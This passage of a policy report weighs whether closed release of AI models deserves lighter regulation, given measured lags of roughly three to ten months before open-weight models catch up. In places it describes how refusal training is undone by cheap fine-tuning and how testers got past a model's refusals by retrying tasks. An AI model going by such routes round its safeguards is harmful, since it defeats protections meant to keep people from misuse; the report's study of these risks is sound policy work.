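# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what that means for lighter regulation of closed release

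## What closed release is, and why open models limit its value

Some companies that build large AI models publish them for anyone to download, run on their own machines and change. Others keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, which is called closed release. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states now place special duties on developers of the most capable models. Some proposals would lighten those duties for closed release, on the grounds that the developer can still see misuse and stop it. This safeguard is limited because downloadable models follow the best closed ones closely. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a person who means harm can use that one instead.

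### Weights and release

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train it, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through that structure and adjusts the numbers until the model's predictions improve. Anyone who has the resulting file and enough computing hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it by adjusting the numbers further with their own data, which costs far less than the original training.

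An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish such models. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through an interface it controls. That may be a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. OpenAI and Anthropic release their strongest models this way. Some arrangements fall in between, such as an early period in which only selected organisations get the model. For a regulator, though, the most important step is the release of the weights themselves, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

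### What a developer can do only while it holds the weights

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for interfaces because a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which people can use. An interface gives the user the tool without the information. Shevlane separates controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) from controls on modification. Controls on use depend on controls on modification, because a user who can retrain a model can train away the refusals the developer built into it. Publishing only part of the information does not solve this problem. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online.

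The developer of a closed model can monitor what people ask of it, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and ban users. When somebody finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards, the developer can fix them for everyone at once, and it can withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds limits on how fast one customer can send requests, and the investigation of abuse after it has happened.

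All of these controls need the user's requests to pass through the developer's servers. A copy on someone else's computer sends the developer no traffic to inspect, and whoever runs it can decline every update. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the loss of these controls as permanent once a model's weights are published. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, but it is weak protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying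 the same tasks a few times.

Closed models can also be stripped of their protections. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Toh and Jain cite work in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to do this. Toh and Jain say that, unlike with an open model, the provider can detect this kind of attack and revoke access. *Beyond Release* (2025) also cautions that neither open nor closed release may fully deal with misuse. Closed release gives a developer the chance to notice misuse and respond to it, but the value of that chance depends on whether the developer is monitoring use.

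Closed release also has drawbacks, and a rule that rewards it would encourage people to accept them. Users of an open-weight model can run it privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear, and some safety research is possible only with the weights. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that controlled access can expose customers' requests to the provider and shut people out through price or eligibility rules.

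### How a model gets its designation

A designation is the legal category that determines what a model's developer must do. Legislators usually assign it by a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) because compute rises with capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it.

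The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed, so reaching the threshold would take roughly a thousand of those chips running at that speed for a year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. It must then assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, secure the model against attack, and track and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk at its own discretion, and a developer above the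 threshold can try to rebut the presumption.

Maldonado objects to the measure in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability as their methods improve, so two equally capable models can fall under different rules. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as an initial filter to select models for a regulator to look at, and would rely on closer evaluation to choose the safeguards each model needs.

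The compute count is the same whether a developer publishes a model's weights or keeps them private. The proposed reduced designation would give a model a lighter category, or fewer duties, because its release is closed. This would add a fact about distribution to a test that otherwise concerns the model itself. There is some precedent, since the Commission may consider how many registered users a model has. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, doubts in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that such facts are usually enough for a definition on their own, though it thinks they are a useful proxy for the kind of risk a model poses. User numbers are also unknown before deployment, as Heim and Koessler note. A developer can announce its release plans in advance, but it can also revise them, and it can publish the weights at any later date.

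### Should release mode count?

The argument for counting it starts from proportionality, the principle that duties should match risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give it a mathematical form. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes. They then adjust the harm that AI adds for the way the developer releases the model:

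E[H_AI,r] = s_r × E[H_AI]

Here E[H_AI] is the expected harm when the model is available through a public API, and s_r is an exposure factor for release condition r. The factor is 1 for a public API and below 1 for access restricted to approved users. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. As an invented example, if a model on a public API would lead to 1,000 attacks a year, of which 2% succeed and do $1 million of damage each, the expected harm is $20 million a year. It would be $6 million with a factor of 0.3 for restricted access, and $40 million with a factor of 2 for open weights. With differences this large, treating the releases alike looks strange.

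Anterola and colleagues describe their numbers as priors chosen for illustration, and they concede that their evidence is weakest on the effectiveness of release conditions. They designed the factor to help compare the safety thresholds that companies set for themselves, and turning it into a legal discount would go beyond that purpose. Such a discount would also not favour every closed release equally. An API open to any paying customer is the baseline in their scheme, so its figure is lower only in comparison with open weights.

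However, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" by their ability to do dangerous things, and models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained that the definition included these models because developers train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can easily train the refusals away (CNAS, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

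Toh and Jain propose that a system's capability determine how it may be released, whereas a reduced designation would lighten regulation because of how a system is released. In their scheme, a regulator first assigns the system to a tier based on what it can do, how autonomously it acts and what damage it could cause. The tier then determines the permitted form of release. In the highest tier, closed release is compulsory and earns the developer no credit. Developers also cannot move a system to a lower tier by declaring a harmless purpose. But if testers show that its safeguards can be removed, the regulator may provisionally place the system in the next tier up.

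MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not it publishes its weights. He opposes favourable treatment of open models, which the United States currently offers. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported in August 2026 that the White House had told American companies its voluntary testing programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. The programme therefore already takes release mode into account, to the disadvantage of closed developers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. MacCarthy also rejects the claim that safety work on open models is pointless because users can undo it. He argues that people can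 also remove the safety features of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training another model on their outputs), and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave the features out.

Separating Heim and Koessler's two stages resolves some of this disagreement. Whether a regulator should examine a model at all depends on what the model can do, and keeping it on a private server doesn't change that. The form of release clearly does affect which safeguards the developer must then maintain. Reducing the required safeguards for a closed model is easier to defend than exempting it from examination.

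### The objection from open models

A serious objection applies even at the second stage. A developer's monitoring, filters and bans affect only people who use that developer's model. They don't stop someone who has downloaded an equally capable model from another developer, removed its refusals and run it privately.

The thought is not new. MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a US government consultation that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would let more and more actors train models comparable to the closed ones of the day, and that some of those actors would share the weights. Commey has since stated the point formally. Suppose that a model's developer withholds its weights, and that a given actor finds substitutes at a constant rate λ. The probability that the actor still has no adequate substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to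 that actor, publishing the weights would add, in expectation,

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

and withholding them denies the actor the same amount. A well-funded group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, so its λ is high and withholding soon denies it very little. An opportunist with no such routes has a λ near zero, and withholding denies that person almost the whole of q. Most of the protection therefore falls on unsophisticated users, and they are the people for whom a free download changes most. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Restriction can still delay some harmful activity, and it can still be the better policy.

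The objection also reveals a gap in the exposure factor, because Anterola and colleagues measure the harm a model adds compared with a world without AI. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, attackers denied the closed one can switch to it, and much of the $14 million that restricted access seemed to save in the example above would not be saved. Added harm should instead be measured against the tools people already have, which is the idea behind the term "marginal risk".

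### The decisions this leaves

The value of closed release depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up, so anyone drafting a rule has to begin with the lag. This is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 by AISI and Epoch AI run from about three to ten months. Nobody knows the lag for a particular model until an open-weight model has matched it, so a rule must either rely on a forecast or react once that happens.

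AISI describes those months as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before the same capability becomes available without the same safeguards. The months help only if defenders use them. In Commey's model, early access gives selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public.

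When an open equivalent arrives, the closed developer still has its controls and its customers, some of whom would never run a model themselves. How much protection remains is a separate question from how much there was before, and the answer could differ by type of misuse.

"Equivalent" also needs a test. An open model is equivalent if it matches the closed model, within a stated margin, on the capability that justified the designation. General ability is a poor guide to this. Commey observes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but a poor one for autonomously breaking into a network.

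Finally, the drafter must include an expiry clause that states when the designation's reduction in duties ends or changes. It is hard to make this clause fair. The closed developer has not changed anything when a competitor publishes an equal open model, and heavier duties on the closed developer will not make the open model safer. But if the reduction stays the same, the developer keeps the benefit even though much of the protection that justified it may be gone.

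## Choosing how to measure the lag

Analysts looking at the same releases can report lags that differ by months because they use different tests, dates and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated a lag of four months from one set of scores, but would have got six months with a stricter rule. A law that specifies a lag in months also has to state how to measure it.

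### Months and points

Unlike the lag, the capability gap is a difference in score on one date, so measuring it requires a scale. One scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number. In April 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through its API. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and GPT-5.5 at 158.2, a gap of 6.6 points.

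Converting a gap in points to a lag in months depends on how fast closed models are improving. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points equals six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. So if closed models start improving faster and the gap in points stays the same, the lag in months shrinks even though open models are no closer in capability.

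A small number of points can also mean a large practical difference. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a testing organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If that relation still held in April 2026, GPT-5.5 could complete tasks about two and a half times as long as those Kimi K2.6 could.

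### Looking back and looking ahead

Someone deciding how to designate a new closed model wants to know how long an open-weight model will take to match it. Nobody can measure this forward-looking lag on the day of the decision, but an analyst can measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines the backward-looking lag as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Open developers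 therefore took 3.4 months to match a closed model's score of 51, but in June nobody could know how long they would take to reach 60.

Averaging only the recent cases in which an open model has already caught up makes the forward-looking lag look too short, because it leaves out the levels that open models haven't yet matched. Suppose closed models reach ten new levels in January. By June, open models have matched four of them, after three months on average, and the other six have gone five months without a match. Even if open models matched those six the next day, the average lag over all ten would be 4.2 months, and it would be higher if they took longer. Statisticians call the six unmatched cases censored observations and use the time elapsed so far as a lower bound on each lag.

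Dating each lag by the open model's release avoids this problem, because the analyst then counts only gaps that have closed, in every year including this one. The drawback is that the figure measures how long open developers took to catch up with older closed models, and they may take more or less time to catch up with the current ones.

Forecasts can stand in for missing measurements, but they are weaker evidence. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to past lags on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The company warned that a single benchmark might be incomplete evidence and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. Developers also announce targets. LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported in June 2026 that Z.ai hoped to have a model in the class of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by early 2027. AISI had seen one of its largest jumps in hacking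 ability from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Z.ai's target implies a lag of very roughly nine months to a year.

### Timing when models cross a threshold

The simplest way to calculate a backward-looking lag uses one benchmark at a time. The analyst marks off score levels, for example every five percentage points. The lag at each level is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so.

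OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, and it was the first model to pass several levels on various benchmarks. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that passed several of the same levels, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. The analyst records this interval as the lag in January 2025, when the open model caught up. If the same two models were first at several levels of one benchmark, the pair counts only once, because two releases could otherwise dominate the average.

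The method works only if the tester has tried all the important models. Suppose another open model had come out in November 2024 and would have passed the same levels, but nobody ran it on this benchmark. The measured lag would then be about two months too long. A careful analyst discards a level when a missing model would probably have changed the result. Doing so takes judgement and leaves fewer cases to average.

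The choice of levels matters too, because models improve in jumps. Suppose that closed models reach 40% on a benchmark in January and 62% in July, and that the best open score jumps from 35% to 62% in December. The lag is 11 months at the 40% level and five months at the 60% level, so threshold crossing gives an average of eight months, while the D − T rule gives five. The eight-month average measures how long open developers took to reach levels that closed models had already passed. A regulator who wants to know the age of the closed model that the best open model now matches should use five months.

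### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is useful only for a while. When every strong model scores close to 100%, or every model close to zero, it can no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which links easy and hard benchmarks so that analysts can compare models that never took the same test. It assumes that

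score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The left side is the score, between 0 and 1, that model m should get on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when x is zero, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

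Ho and colleagues estimated capability, difficulty and slope, which nobody observes directly, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all three sets of values together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, using no information about release dates or training compute. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

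Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its predicted score on ARC-AGI is σ(0.21 × 4.6), or about 72%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 15.4 points below the difficulty, so its predicted score is about 4%. On WeirdML, the predicted scores are about 59% and 23%. The models are 20 ECI points apart, but the difference in their scores is 68 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 36 on WeirdML. Raw percentages from different benchmarks are therefore a poor measure of the capability gap.

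Epoch AI used the index to calculate a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the daily figures. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that model. The day's lag is the time since that date.

The measured lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". Epoch repeatedly refitted the index on random resamples of the scores and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher raises the average to six months. Over the same period, the average capability gap was 8 points, which takes about seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

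The 5% rule makes it easy for an open model to count as caught up, and poor data make it easier still. When a model has few or inconsistent results, its score varies more between refits, so a weaker model comes out ahead more often. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include GPT-5.5's score. Comparing the models within each refit removes some of the error they share, but the rule still favors the open model when the data are uncertain. Epoch has since changed how it fits the index, which is another reason for a rule to name the version it relies on.

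### Choosing the two dates

The lag behind a closed model can be measured from when the developer finishes it, when selected partners get access (if any do), or when access goes on sale to everyone. These dates can be months apart. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 for OpenAI's o3 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model dated 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 against o3's 147.3. It came 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after o3's first publication. The true difference may be smaller if OpenAI was still improving o3 between those two dates.

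Measuring from the date the developer finished the closed model would give the longest lag. That date matters for some risks, such as theft of the weights, but outsiders rarely know it. The date of partner access is the better starting point for measuring preparation time if the partners include the defenders who need to prepare. General release is the better starting point for studying misuse by the public, since most people could not use the closed model before then.

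For the open model, the stop date should be the day people can download the weights, which can be later than the announcement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published the weights after that period. An analyst who uses the announcement date understates the lag by two weeks, during which Z.ai still controlled who used the model.

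A regulator will also learn that an open model has matched a closed one only after a delay. Epoch needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score, and existing scores can shift slightly as new results arrive. A clause that depends on the index should therefore distinguish the date the weights were released from the date someone established that the model was comparable.

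### Errors in the scores

Luck affects any measure of the lag based on the first model to cross a threshold. Suppose ten closed models and two open ones all have a true ability of 48% on some benchmark, and chance makes each result vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability that at least one closed model scores 50% or more is about 95%, compared with about 44% for the open models. A closed model will probably cross first, and an analyst will then record a lag between groups of equal ability. Testing more closed models than open ones therefore makes the lag look longer. Pooling many benchmarks, as the ECI does, reduces the effect of one lucky result.

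Leaked test questions usually make the lag look shorter than it is. A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune a model to the kind of task the benchmark contains. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag. Private benchmarks can overstate it, because a tester who runs a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. If the developer trains on them, the closed model's later scores rise.

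A tester who wants to keep questions away from an open model's developer can run the model through an outside hosting company. Epoch's data include runs of Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through another, Together. A host may introduce faults that make the model perform worse than it should, which again overstates the lag. Comparing several hosts catches the larger faults but can miss subtle ones.

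Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing power the tester gives the model. Ho and colleagues warn that test setups often differ from how people use AI products. Developers may publish only flattering results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The strongest closed models may also be missing from the comparison. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score for cybersecurity but none on the general index. Leaving out such a model makes the closed side look weaker and the lag shorter.

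### Which measure suits which decision

The backward-looking lag on a broad index is a reasonable guide for a general policy on how much closed release should count. The regulator should keep the same dates and tie rule from year to year, because a change in method could easily be mistaken for a change in the lag.

A broad index is less useful when the designation rests on one dangerous capability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted, and worse on one involving images. An open model that specialises in hacking could have an ordinary general score. The Cyber ECI addresses this by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. However, Epoch scales its field-specific indices to rise at the same pace as the general one, so they can't show which field is advancing faster over the long run.

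Even within one field, the measured lag depends on the choice of tasks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and Axios reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop working attacks. On the Cyber ECI as a whole, Epoch AI puts it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI likewise matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, but to one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. If the law is meant to address autonomous attacks on whole networks, the longer exercises are the relevant ones.

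The capability gap between the closed model and the best open-weight model is the right measure of marginal risk on a given day. Evaluators should measure it on tasks close to the feared harm, since a few points on a general index are hard to translate into damage.

Setting an expiry date in advance requires a forecast of the forward-looking lag, and an average is a poor basis for one. Some open equivalents will arrive sooner than average, and the reduced designation would then outlast its justification. The drafter should look at the spread of past lags, treat the time elapsed so far as a lower bound for levels that open models have not yet reached, and decide how often a late expiry date is acceptable. If the reduction instead ends when a particular closed model has an open equivalent, somebody has to test the two models against each other.

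## Estimating the lag in general capability

A reduced designation is much easier to justify if the lag is nearer ten months than three. The main argument for it would then hold for most of a year after a closed model's release, instead of weakening after about three months.

### The published estimates

The lag used to be longer. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that open models trailed by about a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model of that summer, came out 16 months after GPT-4, which open developers had been trying to match. Gaps on single benchmarks could also be large. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 29 on competition mathematics.

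In October 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate an average lag of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and an average capability gap of 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. These figures are only weak evidence of a slight widening, because the earlier lag is an average over levels of capability and the later one an average over days, and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

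Epoch AI has also compared Chinese with American models on the same index. This is nearly a comparison of open with closed models, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But the average lag since 2023 was longer than in the October estimate, at seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is partly because Epoch AI left out Meta's Llama models, which led the open field for some of that time. It also counted two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other, whereas the October estimate allowed any difference too small to be statistically significant.

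The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts open models' lag in the third quarter of 2025 at four months on the Artificial Analysis index and at most eight months on METR's time horizons. The index figure uses eight benchmarks that cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. AISI offers two possible explanations for the difference. Developers that trail the leaders may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or open models may have more trouble with long tasks. The second explanation would matter more to a regulator, because a model that does poorly on long tasks is less useful for misuse that takes many steps.

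The largest recent estimates of the lag come from a 2026 analysis that timed about 110 threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, first decide which crossings to count, then overruled some of its exclusions. The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI had access to one of the private sets, FrontierMath, and testers had run another, ARC-AGI, through closed developers' APIs. If this raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed some thresholds too early.

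*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the shortest estimate of the lag in 2026, 3.4 months, based on the Artificial Analysis index in June. It considers only the 23 open-weight releases, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. The smallest lag among the 23 was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines four benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task such as repairing software or researching a question. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scored higher than Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model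 and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, has less faith in composite scores. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he put the lag at about six months, saw no sign of it shrinking, and thought a lag of six to nine months was most likely in the future. He suspects that the Artificial Analysis index overstates the ability of open models, because public benchmarks are easier to overfit and the leading American companies know better which abilities matter to users.

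| Estimate | Data | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 report | Benchmark scores | 2024 | About a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months; 7 points |
| UK AI Security Institute | Artificial Analysis index | Third quarter of 2025 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | METR time horizons | Third quarter of 2025 | At most 8 months |
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
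| Lambert | Own judgement | February 2026 | About 6 months; 6 to 9 expected |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months (6 with a strict rule); 8 points |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | 17 June 2026 | 3.4 months |
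| Cloutier and colleagues | 4 agentic benchmarks | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |

A regulator who needs a single figure for 2026 could reasonably use six months. The strict version of the ECI estimate, Lambert's judgement and the slower of the two agentic cases all give this figure. The estimates of three to four months depend either on a lenient rule for ties or on public benchmarks that open developers may have optimised their models for. The estimate of eight to ten months from private benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Even if it is somewhat too high, it suggests that open models are further behind on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

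### Whether the gap narrowed in 2024 and 2025

The lag narrowed sharply during 2024 and widened again in 2025. Comparing the published averages can't show this because each uses its own method, but a consistent series is easy to make from the model scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The table below gives the backward-looking lag and the capability gap on the day of release for some of the open-weight models that set a new open record.

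| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (revised) | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
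| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

In the spring of 2024, open models were far behind closed ones in time but only slightly behind in capability. Closed models had improved by less than two points in the 13 months after GPT-4, so a model three points behind the leader was more than a year behind it. In July, Llama 3.1 nearly closed the gap. Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. The 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are therefore a poor measure of how far open models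 trailed then, since Llama 3.1 had also matched a closed model that was only a month old.

The table shows each lag on release day, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next open record. GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind when it came out and 7.9 months behind just before Kimi K3, which cut the lag to 4.4 months. The scores are also uncertain by a couple of points either way, so no single row deserves much weight. But the lag was above five months for most releases after January 2025, and the gap in points grew fairly steadily until Kimi K3.

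Two other estimates agree with this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap narrowed in the 18 months to January 2025, and that how it changed afterwards depended on the test. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. The trend was the same on its private and public benchmarks, which share no tests, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain it.

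*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and seems to show the opposite, with the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then narrowing to between two and three and a half months. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of starting point. Open models appear to catch up if the comparison starts at V3, but to fall back if it starts at R1, which came out less than four weeks later.

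The 9.8-month estimate is also doubtful. It comes from matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus on a version of the index built around the hard benchmarks of 2026. Models from 2023 and 2024 do badly on these benchmarks, and rankings near the bottom of a scale are noisy. The ECI places V3 more than six points above Claude 3 Opus. Cloutier and colleagues, using benchmarks from the period, found V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older. V3's estimated lag is therefore three, seven or ten months, depending on the tests.

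Cloutier and colleagues make the stronger claim that open developers take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They measure how long an open model took to match the first closed model in each of three eras. In the first era, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1. In the reasoning era, the revised R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and in the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

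Three intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and the second is disputable. On the ECI, the original R1 had already passed o1-preview in January 2025, after 4.3 months. The third interval depends on which model started the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in use, but GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks, and open developers took six months to match it. If the last two intervals are 4.3 and six months, open developers are taking longer to catch up.

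Their account of the mechanism is more convincing. A closed developer finds a new technique and pulls ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. This fits late 2024, when o1 opened a gap of nearly ten points and R1 removed two-thirds of it a month later. If the gap moves in cycles like this, a regulator will find a wide gap just after a closed breakthrough and a narrow one just after a strong open release, and should not base a rule on either measurement alone.

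### An 8-point gap and a four-month lag

Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap for early 2026 to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, yet the estimated lag for the same period is only four months. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, closed models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

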